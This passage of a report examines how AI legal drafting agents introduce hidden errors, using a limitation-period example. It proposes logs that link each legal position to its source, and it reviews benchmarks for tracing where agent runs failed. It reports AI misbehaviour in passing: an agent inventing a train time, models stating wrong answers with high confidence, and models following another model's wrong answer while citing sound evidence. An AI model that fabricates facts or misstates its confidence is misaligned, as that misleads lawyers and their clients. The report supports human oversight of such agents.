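No published experiment appears to have planted a wrong legal rule in an AI draft and counted how many practising lawyers caught it, but lawyers' reports are consistent with the problem. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), some public defenders found misleading summaries harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One, who had used the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, gave the hypothetical example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a case that, when opened, does not support it.

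Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* argues that lawyers miss AI errors mainly because their usual proofreading skills aren't suited to finding them, and less because of carelessness. This is a practitioner's opinion, but it fits the seller's letter, in which a proofreader would find nothing to correct.

The closest trial in law is a randomised study of about 100 upper-level law students, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. In its last stage, all of the students used AI to revise a legal memo they had written. Weaker memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse, apparently because some good students accepted changes they should have rejected. The trial included no planted errors, so it does not measure how often reviewers catch them.

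The best available evidence on detection rates comes from outside law. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed each of 800 online workers one picture with a short scenario, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The study left some of the reasoning intact, planted one type of error in the rest, and asked the workers whether the reasoning they saw contained a factual or logical error.

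| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

When the researchers had planted no error, 15.5% of readers still reported one, so some readers who seemed to catch a planted error were probably raising false alarms too. A missing step raised the share reporting an error by 24 percentage points from that baseline, while contradictions and inventions raised it by more than 50. Readers of reasoning with a missing step agreed with the verdict almost as much as readers of intact reasoning (4.00 against 4.21 on a seven-point scale).

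Phrases such as "without doubt" in the reasoning also led fewer readers to report an error, although they did not change how far readers agreed with the verdict. Legal drafts often use such confident language, and demand letters require it.

A second model would not necessarily catch the error. Park and colleagues had several models check the same reasoning. The models caught contradictions and inventions with high accuracy but were far less reliable at catching omissions. Omissions were also the most common fault the researchers found in reasoning that models had produced without planted errors.

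The question readers were asked may exaggerate the difference, because a person could notice a missing step without considering it a "factual or logical error". Moral scenarios also have no statute to look up, and a lawyer who is liable for a mistake should read more carefully than an online worker. But these readers saw the reasoning that contained the gap, whereas the solicitor sees only the list of instalments that the faulty reasoning produced.

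### Whether explanations and sources help

Since the letter doesn't show the rule, an obvious remedy is to show the reviewer more. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that what the reviewer sees makes a difference. In the study, people checked information that AI had taken from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had made the wrong ones plausible.

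Some participants checked the answers against the full article. Others saw three paragraphs that a search program had picked from it, and a third group saw an explanation written by a language model. Both shorter forms saved time. Participants who read the paragraphs were about as accurate as those who read the full article, but those who read the model's explanations caught fewer errors. For complex answers, readers seemed to do better with the full article.

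The explanations were biased by design because the model was told to justify each answer, though it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. A model told to look for mistakes might give more helpful explanations. But many systems ask the agent to explain its own work, which is close to the condition that did worst.

The text of section 5 would help the seller's solicitor more than an explanation would. The section contains the words "simple contract", so a lawyer who remembers that the contract is a deed could see the problem at once. An explanation might say only that the agent had excluded the older instalments under the six-year rule, which sounds right.

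Showing source passages can make a wrong legal answer look correct, a problem that the animal articles could not reveal. Irons and colleagues had the search program look for paragraphs that resembled the answer under review, which usually finds the relevant part of a short article. In the deed case, a search for text resembling "limitation period: six years" would return section 5, and the solicitor would see a genuine source that supports the wrong number. Section 8, which governs the claim, might not appear.

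Effort also affects whether people correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A solicitor can approve the letter in seconds, but to check the limitation period they have to open the deed and then the Act.

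### Why stated confidence is a poor guide

A busy reviewer might check only the answers the system sounds unsure about, and so miss errors it states confidently. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) describe giving 60 problems in Indian contract law to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI early in 2026 and asking each system to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a rating of 9 or 10 on 19 of the 60 problems (31.7%), Perplexity on 9 (15.0%) and ChatGPT on 4 (6.7%).

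Ten of the problems dealt with specific performance, a court order that makes a party carry out its contract. Indian courts used to have wide discretion to refuse such orders, but Parliament narrowed that discretion in 2018. ChatGPT answered 70% of these problems correctly, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. On the first 20 problems, which covered settled topics such as offer and acceptance, the systems scored between 80% and 100%. Each percentage is based on only ten questions, so one answer changes it by ten points.

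John and colleagues suspect that older judgments outweigh the amendment in the models' training data, but could not examine that data. Huang and colleagues found the opposite tendency in Chinese law, where models applied the new code to disputes that the old statutes governed. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a model's mistakes will always favour the older or the newer rule.

John and colleagues acknowledge that telling each system to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict may have raised the confidence ratings. But a lawyer who wants a usable draft often asks for something similar. In any case, the seller's letter doesn't contain a confidence rating.

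The same paper reports a survey of 380 Indian law students on how often they compared AI-generated citations with a database of law reports. Students who had encountered fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5, and those who had never encountered one averaged 2.8. Bad experiences may teach students to check, or students who check more may find more fabrications. Either way, this check protects them mainly against invented cases.

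### Why court records mostly show visible errors

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about false material generated by AI, had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal AI. The database grew by about five cases a day, though some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin had not yet found in May.

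The database is good evidence that lawyers and litigants often fail to check their citations. It can't show how common the deed error is, because it includes only cases in which a court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and, normally, found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. Someone must therefore have noticed the error, connected it with AI and brought it before a judge who wrote about it.

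Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* examined 342 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 and found that 91% involved hallucinated cases and citations. This was a student project, so the exact figure may not be reliable, but the selection process would produce this pattern.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose AI introduces 1,000 visible errors and 1,000 hidden errors, which leave no trace in the document, and courts expose one in five of the visible errors but only one in a thousand of the hidden ones. The database would then contain 200 visible errors and one hidden error. Hidden errors would make up half of all errors but only about 0.5% of those in the database.

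The parties' incentives also make this error less likely to be exposed than an invented case. An opponent who finds an invented case in a brief gains by telling the judge, but the buyer of the printing business gains nothing by telling the seller that the claim is £200,000 too low. If the seller settles for £150,000, no court will examine the claim.

Charlotin's database includes misrepresented case law as well as invented authorities. Professional research tools can also produce errors that courts notice. LLRX reports that in *United States v. Farris*, in April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. In these situations, though, the judge could compare a statement in the filing with its source.

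The seller's case is hypothetical, and searching court decisions would be a poor way to find a real one. A negligence claim against the solicitor or a firm's audit of its own files would be more likely to reveal one. Even then, the investigator would need to know that an agent had chosen the limitation period. Without a record of the run, the error would look like an ordinary mistake by the solicitor.

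### What lawyers have to verify

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties of competence and supervision to generative AI. According to the summary of this guidance in *From Process to Evidence* (2026), lawyers should understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and verify its output to a degree that suits the task and the tool.

Under this standard, reading the final draft may be enough for some tasks. If an agent has only shortened a letter that the lawyer wrote, the lawyer can compare the two versions. In the deed task, however, the limitation period determines whether the seller claims half the debt or all of it. It therefore needs a proper check, but the solicitor can't check a rule that the letter does not mention.

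The American opinion does not bind an English solicitor, but the High Court took a similar approach in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a case about fabricated citations. Lawyers who use AI for legal research must check that research against authoritative sources before relying on it to advise a client or in court. Because the duty covers the research itself, a solicitor who approved the letter without looking at the limitation point would have trouble showing that she had met it.

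Some newer court rules require much less. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one American state's rules, under which filers must verify that the legal authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". This is a sensible response to invented cases, but it wouldn't catch a real statute that doesn't apply, and it wouldn't cover a demand letter, which isn't a court filing.

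A duty to verify in proportion to the task still leaves the lawyer to decide which of an agent's many steps to check. Repeating every step would use up the time the agent saved. It is reasonable to start with any legal rule that removed something from the claim or closed a line of inquiry, because those are the least likely to show in the draft. Lawyers already supervise junior colleagues this way. A partner who gets a claim for five instalments from a trainee doesn't need to redo the addition, but should ask why the other five were left out.

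Asking does not guarantee the right answer. The duty is to take reasonable care, and a competent solicitor could read "six years, section 5", forget for a moment that the contract was a deed, and approve the letter. But a trainee can usually explain which rule they used and why, while the agent's notes contain only "limitation period: 6".

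## What a run must record

The note "limitation period: 6" doesn't show which section the agent applied or why, so the system has to record the reason when the agent stores the value.

### What a transcript leaves out

Most agent software can save a run's messages or a list of its tool calls with their inputs and results. For the seller's run, the list would include a search that returned section 5 and a filter that kept instalments due on or after 1 December 2020, but neither entry would connect the section with the date.

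In a run this short, a lawyer could guess the connection. But if the agent had also looked up how long a UK company must keep its tax records, which is generally six years as well, the "6" in its notes could have come from either search. The lawyer couldn't tell which from the order of the calls.

An agent may retrieve ten passages and rely on only one of them, or on something it learned in training. *MemShift* (2026), which studies AI systems' memory of personal information, warns that a list of what a model read or cited is not a reliable record of what its answer depends on. Counting everything the model read as a source would also make the links useless, because section 5 would become a source for the buyer's address.

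Scientists who automate their computing have the same problem. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) points out that an ordinary log can record that one task used another's output but not why the system took that path. It recommends recording the decisions explicitly.

A transcript is sometimes enough to find an error. *Debug a Fan-Out RAG Agent With Tracing*, a demonstration by the tracing software company Langfuse, describes a customer support agent that gave a wrong answer about rate limits. The trace showed that the agent had classified the question as "rate limits" but searched with a filter for "billing", a conflict that anyone reading the trace can see. In the seller's trace, however, a search about contract debts returned a section about contract debts, so nothing looks wrong until someone compares the section with the deed.

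### The position record

A position record is a log entry that links a legal position to its source passage, scope, date, validity check and later uses. The table lists eight fields, filled in for the seller's run.

| Field | What it should contain | Entry for the seller's run |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | The rule as a full sentence | The seller has six years from each due date to sue for that instalment |
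| Passage and version | The exact words, their source and the version | *Limitation Act 1980*, section 5, "An action founded on simple contract…"; official text as it stood on 1 December 2026 |
| Jurisdiction | The legal system whose rule this is | England and Wales |
| Date of applicability | The event that determines which law applies, and its date | Each instalment falling due, 1 March 2016 to 1 March 2025 |
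| Validity check | What someone or something checked, where, when and with what result | Section 5 is in force; legislation database, 1 December 2026 |
| Conditions | Each fact the rule requires, with the page that proves it | Simple contract: no page cited |
| Accepted by | The person or program that allowed later steps to use the rule | The agent, at step 2; no person |
| Used by | Every later step that relied on it, and the effect | Step 3 dropped five instalments worth £200,000; step 4 set the total at £200,000; step 5 set the floor at £140,000; step 6 drafted the letter |

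The conditions field makes the error visible. Section 5 applies to simple contracts, so the agent has to cite a page showing that this contract is one. No such page exists, and the signature page shows that the parties executed a deed. If the agent leaves the entry blank, a program can flag it without any legal analysis.

The agent might instead write "yes, the debt is unsecured". A program would count the field as complete, but a lawyer could see that the evidence is about a different question. The field should therefore require a page reference instead of a yes or no. It should also accept "unknown", because an agent that has to give an answer is more likely to guess.

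The other entries about the law look sound because the jurisdiction and dates are right and section 5 passes the validity check. The passage field gives the solicitor a second chance to catch the error, since it contains the words "simple contract". A correct record would cite section 8 and the signature page, and its last field would show that the filter dropped nothing.

In the Chinese dispute over a 2016 guarantee, the date field would show whether the agent had chosen the law by the date of the guarantee or the date of the judgment. For a court decision, the passage field should also identify whose words it contains, so that a party's argument isn't mistaken for the court's holding. The validity field should name the exact authority checked. An entry for *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* alone would show that nobody had checked *Casey*, the overruled case it relied on.

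An opinion piece in Legal Reader proposes an "action receipt" for each thing an agent does in a law firm, listing the matter, the data used, the permission and the lawyer's approval. The system that carries out the action should generate the receipt, so that the firm doesn't rely only on the agent's account. A receipt for the seller's letter would show that a solicitor had approved it, but not which limitation rule the letter relied on.

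The same division of work suits a position record. The search tool can supply the passage, version and time of retrieval, and the calculation program can log which value it used. The model would write only the proposition and the conditions.

### Following the links in both directions

The "used by" entries turn separate records into a dependency graph, a diagram in which each arrow runs from a value to something derived from it. The main path through the seller's run is:

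section 5 → "6" → cut-off date → five instalments → £200,000 → letter

A second arrow runs from £200,000 to the £140,000 floor. The list of instalments also depends on the payment schedule in the deed, and the floor depends on the solicitor's instruction to use 70%.

A backward query starts from a conclusion and follows the arrows in reverse. From the letter, it leads through the total and the cut-off date to section 5. The graph can explain an omission, such as why the 2018 instalment isn't in the letter, only if it has an entry for that instalment, so the filter must log what it removed as well as what it kept.

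A forward query starts from a withdrawn position and finds everything derived from it. A query from section 5 returns the cut-off date, the list, the total, the floor and the letter. The floor is easy to overlook because a solicitor can correct the letter without opening the note where the agent stored £140,000. If the agent had saved the six-year rule to a shared memory, the query could also reach other clients' files.

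*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) adds that, during repairs, each new query should start from whatever has changed and any earlier check that failed. If the first round of repairs missed the floor, it would stay on the list for the second.

A forward query lists things to recheck, and some of them may be fine. *TRACE* (2026) makes this distinction for agents' memories, using a travel plan as an example. A later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate the plan, but a confirmed change of destination can. Similarly, if Parliament amended section 5 only for future contracts, a forward query would still list letters about old contracts, even though those letters needed no change.

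Wang, Wu and colleagues used a simulation unrelated to law to test how much recorded links can help (*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, 2026). An agent checked linked items, such as software packages, over many conversations and later decided which ones to publish. A package might pass because it used a component with a valid signing key. A later notice would announce that the key was no longer valid, without naming the package.

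With an ordinary memory that stored facts separately, the agent published 62% of the items that should have failed because of something they depended on. The researchers' system, Tether, recorded what each verdict depended on and withdrew the verdict if any of that support failed. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of such items and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything.

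These figures come from conversations in which each link appeared alongside the verdict it supported. When the links came up in a different conversation, the agent using Tether published 9.4% to 22.1% of the failing items. The seller's agent should therefore record the section and its conditions when it writes "6", instead of reconstructing them at the end. The researchers also found that showing the links to the agent was less safe than having the software withdraw the verdicts.

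In the simulation, a notice or a failed check revealed each failure. The seller's agent would get no such signal, because section 5 hasn't changed. Someone has to discover that the section doesn't fit the deed before the forward query can find the damage.

A withdrawn position should stay in the record. *PACMI* (2026) argues that an outdated record is still the right answer to a question about the past. If the seller later complains, the firm will need to know why it demanded only £200,000.

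### Truth maintenance

Programs stored reasons with beliefs long before language models existed. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes programs that record a justification for each belief and use it to identify the assumptions the belief depends on. When a program retracts an assumption, it updates the beliefs that depended on it. Doyle developed the method further in a 1979 paper, and researchers now call these programs justification-based truth maintenance systems. They withdraw a belief that loses its justification unless another justification still supports it.

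The program can also use the recorded reasons to work out where to go back to when it finds a contradiction. Suppose the seller objects that the buyer owes £400,000. Undoing only the latest step would make the program redraft the letter and reach the same total, so it instead follows the recorded reasons back to the assumptions behind the total, including the six-year period. Doyle called this dependency-directed backtracking.

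In the 1979 system, a belief could also depend on the absence of another. A programmer could express the six-year rule as "six years, unless the contract is a deed". Once the program had a record that the contract was a deed, it would withdraw the six-year period and every conclusion that depended on it. This would have corrected the seller's claim only if someone had entered both the exception and the fact in a form the program could match.

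Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system of 1986 labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that would support it. Suppose the seller had also released the buyer from the 2016 instalment in a later deed. Two of the labels would be:

- 2016 instalment excluded: {six-year period}, {release}
- 2017 instalment excluded: {six-year period}

If the solicitor replaces six years with twelve, the 2017 instalment comes back into the claim, but the 2016 instalment stays out because of the release. The correct claim would then be for nine instalments, or £360,000. The labels let the program compare both versions of the claim without starting again.

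A truth maintenance system doesn't check whether its premises are true. Given section 5 as a premise, it would keep the total at £200,000 until someone withdrew the premise. Early systems worked with formal statements, and the program recorded the links between them exactly. A legal agent works with ordinary language, so a model usually has to identify the links, and it can miss some.

### PROV and OpenTelemetry

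Two existing standards could hold part of a position record. PROV is a general model for describing provenance, the recorded link from a value to the source and steps that produced it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted it as a web standard in 2013. Moreau and Missier (2013) edited the main specification, *PROV-DM*, and its contributors included someone from legislation.gov.uk, the UK's official legislation site.

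PROV has three core classes. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a number. An activity uses or produces entities, and an agent is the person or software responsible for an activity. In the seller's run, the entities include section 5, the "6" and the letter. The activities include the search and the filter, and the agents include the language model and the solicitor. PROV can record that the filter used the "6" and produced the list of five instalments, which is enough for backward and forward queries.

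A complete PROV graph of the run could still show no error, because the agent did derive the "6" from section 5. PROV's core classes don't include a jurisdiction, the date a rule applied or the conditions for applying it. PROV allows extensions for particular fields, so a legal publisher or law firm could add these.

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) built *PROV-AGENT*, an extension for AI agents that records prompts, responses, model settings and tool runs. They applied it to a metal 3D printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. A language model helps choose the settings for each layer, and each choice informs the next, so one bad decision can affect the rest of the object. The resulting graph lets an engineer trace a decision back to its inputs or forward to the layers it affected. The preliminary evaluation demonstrated these queries but did not measure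 whether engineers found errors faster.

The extension connects each response to the prompt as a whole. If the prompt contained both section 5 and section 8, the graph would show that the model had received both but not which one it had applied. A position record names the passage the model applied.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the monitoring data that software produces. Its basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define common names for details such as the agent's version, the model and the amount of text processed. A firm can use these spans to reconstruct the order of a run, find a slow search or see which model wrote a draft.

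As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defined a separate span for retrieval and made recording the search query and the retrieved documents optional. It recommended at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document, so a log entry for section 5 could consist of a document number and a score of 0.95. It listed no standard field for a statute's version, jurisdiction or date of application.

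Developers can add their own fields, but the standard is still changing. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), an article for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June. On 21 August the conventions were still in development, with no official release. A firm that adopts them now should record which version it uses, or later software may misread its old logs.

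### What the reviewer should see

A solicitor approving a letter needs only a short list of the positions that determined the result and what each one excluded, not the whole graph. The list below covers the deed example and two earlier ones.

| Task | Position | What it excluded | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand under the deed | Six years to sue, section 5 | Five instalments worth £200,000 | That the contract is a simple contract |
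| Search of old injury enquiries | Three years from injury, section 11 | Every file with an earlier injury | When each client learned of the illness |
| Advice to a dismissed employee | Two years' service required | The whole unfair dismissal claim | Why the employer dismissed her |

Each row points the reviewer to a specific question that isn't apparent from the draft. The seller's solicitor would see that £200,000 depends on a fact nobody has confirmed, and could settle the point by reading the deed.

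To choose which positions to list, the software could recalculate the result without each one:

effect of a position = result without it − actual result

In the original deed example, the limitation rule has an effect of £200,000, because removing it raises the claim from £200,000 to £400,000. But this test can miss a position when another position excludes the same item. In the version with a release, removing only the release changes nothing, because the six-year rule still excludes the 2016 instalment. The release would therefore drop off the list, although it decides whether the claim includes £40,000 once the solicitor corrects the limitation period. To avoid this, the software should list every position behind each excluded item, as de Kleer's labels do.

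The list should show each position with its source passage and the page from the client's file that is supposed to satisfy its conditions. The results of Irons and colleagues favour source passages over a model's explanations. Putting section 5 next to the signature page of the deed would show the mismatch.

This design is a proposal, and no published experiment appears to have tested it with practising lawyers.

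### Stated reasons, confidential material and unread logs

A model's stated reason may not be what led to its answer. In experiments by Gong and colleagues, models sometimes cited the right evidence but still followed another model's wrong answer. The seller's agent could likewise cite section 5 even though it took "six years" from its training or an old memory.

Software can establish some of the links without relying on the model's account. If the filter accepts a cut-off date only when it is submitted with the number of the position record it came from, the log will show which record supplied the date. The link from section 5 to the "6" will still depend on what the model wrote.

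This uncertainty does limited harm when reviewing one letter, because the solicitor can check whether section 5 fits the deed, whatever made the model choose six years. It matters more for preventing the next error, because a better search tool wouldn't remove the "6" if it came from an old memory.

Logs can also contain material that a client is entitled to keep private. In English law, legal professional privilege generally protects confidential communications between lawyer and client about legal advice from disclosure to an opponent. A full log of the seller's run would contain the client's instructions and the £140,000 floor, which the buyer would want to know.

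Monitoring software often avoids this risk by recording less. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, AI monitoring data leaves out prompts and tool arguments by default because they may be sensitive. It includes only details such as the model's name, the amount of text processed and the duration. With these settings, a log of the seller's run would contain neither section 5 nor the "6".

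A law firm therefore has to record more than the default and restrict who can read the record, including at outside companies that host its monitoring tools. The position record can refer to a page in the client's file instead of copying it. Even so, an entry such as "five instalments excluded as out of time" reveals legal advice and needs the same protection as the rest of the file.

Finally, few people will read a complete log. According to OpenTelemetry, recorded messages can be large, and many tools display them as raw data, which is hard to read. A program can search the full log when something has gone wrong, but a solicitor approving a routine letter needs the short list. If that list grew to forty positions, she would probably skim it too, so positions that excluded something and lack evidence for a condition should come first.

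### Who must keep logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and the administration of justice
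- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product safety laws

Other articles of the Act make the provider, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name, responsible for building in this capability. Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months.

Most law firms' agents probably fall outside the duty. In the field of justice, Annex III covers systems intended to help courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts. It also covers systems with a similar role in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. An agent that drafts a demand letter for one party isn't in either group. In addition, the seller's solicitor works in England, where the Act isn't part of domestic law.

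Even for a covered system, Article 12 doesn't require a position record. The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, and help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

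*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. It proposes also recording who had authority at each stage, when someone exercised oversight, what the system's answers were based on and who made the final decision. This is one interpretation of Article 12, and the paper illustrates it with an invented hiring process and a Canadian case about an airline's chatbot.

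The seller's solicitor has a more immediate reason to keep a position record, because it would show what she had to check under *Ayinde* and whether anyone had checked it.

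## Finding the faulty step in a recorded run

Suppose the seller complains that the letter should have demanded £400,000, and the firm still has the trajectory. The firm wants to know which step went wrong so that it can fix the cause and check other files for the same mistake. Researchers call this task failure attribution. An investigator, usually another language model, receives the original request and the trajectory of the failed run. It must identify the faulty step and, if several agents shared the work, the agent responsible.

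### Which step counts as faulty

Correcting the earliest wrong step wouldn't always have changed the outcome. If the seller's agent had begun by noting the wrong date for the deed and then never used that date, the note would be the earliest mistake, but correcting it would leave the demand at £200,000.

The origin step can also differ from the step whose correction changes the result when a run contains two mistakes. Suppose the firm's software has a faulty template that caps the limitation period at six years for any unsecured debt. The cap made no difference in the original run because the agent had already found a six-year period. If someone corrected only the search, the template would cut twelve years back to six when the period was stored at step 2, and the letter would stay the same. Writing "12" at step 2 would fix the letter, even though the search is still the origin step.

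Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction turns failure into success. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, then

decisive step = the smallest t for which Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0.

Which step is decisive depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that later actions are corrected too. Then the template would do no damage, and the search would be the decisive step. If the software carries on as before, the decisive step is storage. Differences like this may partly explain why Wang and colleagues placed the origin before the labelled decisive step in 37 of 88 runs.

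### Reading the log from start to finish

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the standard benchmark for this task and the source of most of the 95 failed runs discussed earlier. It contains 184 runs. For each of 126 runs, an algorithm assembled a team of agents. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and step, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

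The researchers then tested three ways of using a language model as the judge:

- **All at once.** The judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads one more step at a time and stops at the first mistake it sees.
- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

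With GPT-4o as the judge, reading the whole log at once identified the agent at fault most accurately (53.5%), while reading it step by step was best for identifying the exact faulty step, but with an accuracy of only 14.2%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy in identifying the exact step.

A step-by-step judge would probably pass over the search in the seller's run, unless the deed had already appeared in the log.

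### Tracing the error backwards

Many newer methods work out which steps used which earlier results, much like the dependency graph described above, and then follow those links back from the failure. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another used it to compare the rankings at step 16, and the team gave the wrong total at step 19. The table was correct, but the second agent had overlooked *Demon Slayer*. The links led from the total back to the comparison, and the judge found the mistake by checking that comparison against the table.

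*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to build an influence graph and another to read it. The second agent starts at a suspicious step and moves the blame to an earlier one only if it can confirm from the original log that the later step inherited the error.

These methods and stronger models have raised the scores well above those of 2025.

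| Method and model | Runs | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three 2025 methods, GPT-4o | Average of both groups | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Whole log at once, Claude Opus 5 | 125 from algorithm-built teams | 67.2% | 46.4% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 125 from algorithm-built teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Whole log at once, Claude Opus 5 | 58 from Magentic-One | 50.0% | 22.4% |
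| Bakish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 58 from Magentic-One | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The 2025 figures average tests with and without the correct answer, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. Across both of its groups combined, Bakish and colleagues' method identifies the exact step in about 47% of runs. Deng and colleagues' method therefore does better overall, but it still names the wrong step in almost half of the runs.

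The way a run is presented greatly affects some models' accuracy. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the algorithm-built runs rose from 20.6% to 48.4%. A firm could group the steps in its own logs this way at almost no cost.

Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, go further and use the backward trace to repair the run. Their system, also called PIVOT, makes the agent write a plan, compares the plan with what happened, and works as follows:

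1. Start from a requirement that the output fails to meet.
2. Follow the steps behind that part of the output backwards, comparing each with what the tools returned.
3. Stop at the earliest step that this evidence contradicts.
4. Keep everything before that step and redo the rest.
5. Check the new output against all of the requirements.

In one test, an agent planned a visit to a scenic area at 17:35, although the site closed at 17:00. The backward trace led to the agent's choice of train. The agent had searched for trains and found only one, at 16:30, but invented another at 06:40 and built the day around it. The system then searched for trains again and rebuilt the itinerary.

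A trace of the seller's letter would lead back to section 5 and could easily end there without revealing a fault, unless it also included the deed. PIVOT has the same weakness on general research questions, where failures typically came from evidence the agent never retrieved.

Locating the error also seems to contribute less to PIVOT's success than its design suggests. On travel tasks, removing the stage that traces errors lowered the score by 4.2 points on average, while removing the final check against the requirements lowered it by 13.3.

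### How far to trust the labels

*Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that Who&When defines a decisive error by what a correction would change, but the experts labelled the runs by reading the logs, without correcting each step and rerunning the system. Some labels may miss the real cause. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued an answer that no agent had written. The experts mostly attributed these failures to other agents.

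Crude methods can also do as well as a GPT-4o judge on these runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a program that looks for error messages, repetition and drift from the task. The program identified the correct step in 17.2% of the Magentic-One runs, the same share as the judge. Always choosing the last step was correct in 12.1%. The seller's run contains no error messages or repetition, so looking for them would not help.

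Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with 12,326 failed runs, has more reliable labels. Its creators started with successful runs, introduced one error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). Deng and colleagues named the correct step in 80.3% of a 300-run sample. But a judge that only read the whole log also did far better, scoring 69.7% with the same model, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark. The introduced errors may be easier to notice than natural ones.

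The same procedure would suit legal agents. Researchers could take a run that correctly applied section 8, replace the passage with section 5, and see whether a judge finds the swap. None of the benchmarks discussed here does this, because their tasks cover general research, software, shopping and customer service.

### Longer runs and AgentProcessBench

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the first error without knowing if the run failed. It contains 1,000 runs, of which 472 succeeded. Human experts labelled each of the 8,509 agent steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. Once an agent makes a mistake, every step that depends on it also counts as incorrect until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Under this rule, all six steps of the seller's run would be incorrect, and the search would be the first error.

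The best of the 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but gave the right answer about the first error in only 65.8% of runs. On the longest quarter of runs, accuracy in locating the first error fell by 10.79 to 21.67 points, depending on the model. Accuracy on individual steps fell less, by 3.8 to 13.49 points.

Fewer than three in ten runs of any type reached 16 steps, so "longest" is relative. A legal agent that reviews hundreds of documents could produce a much longer log. Fan and colleagues also found that even the best models tended to mark too many steps as correct, which is a serious weakness when the error is a plausible but wrong legal rule.

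### Replay with one value changed

Instead of judging a log by reading it, an investigator can change something and run part of the task again. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, introduced earlier, restarted failed coding runs from many points to measure

V(t) = P(success if the agent continues after step t).

If V, the chance of success, falls from 0.6 to 0.1 at one step, the agent probably lost the task there. Four strong judges, including GPT-6 Astra, often disagreed with these measurements. The chance of success did not fall at all at 66% of the steps they blamed, and only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest fall. A human expert did little better, as the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 labelled steps that were tested.

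This method can miss the faulty step when the agent strongly prefers the wrong legal rule. Suppose the agent would wrongly choose section 5 in 95 out of 100 attempts. Its chance of success is then about 5% before it starts, and the search lowers that chance only from 5% to zero. Because the drop is so small, no step stands out, and the task looks almost impossible from the outset.

Changing a stored value avoids this problem, because the investigator supplies the alternative instead of waiting for the agent to find it. For the seller's run, the procedure is:

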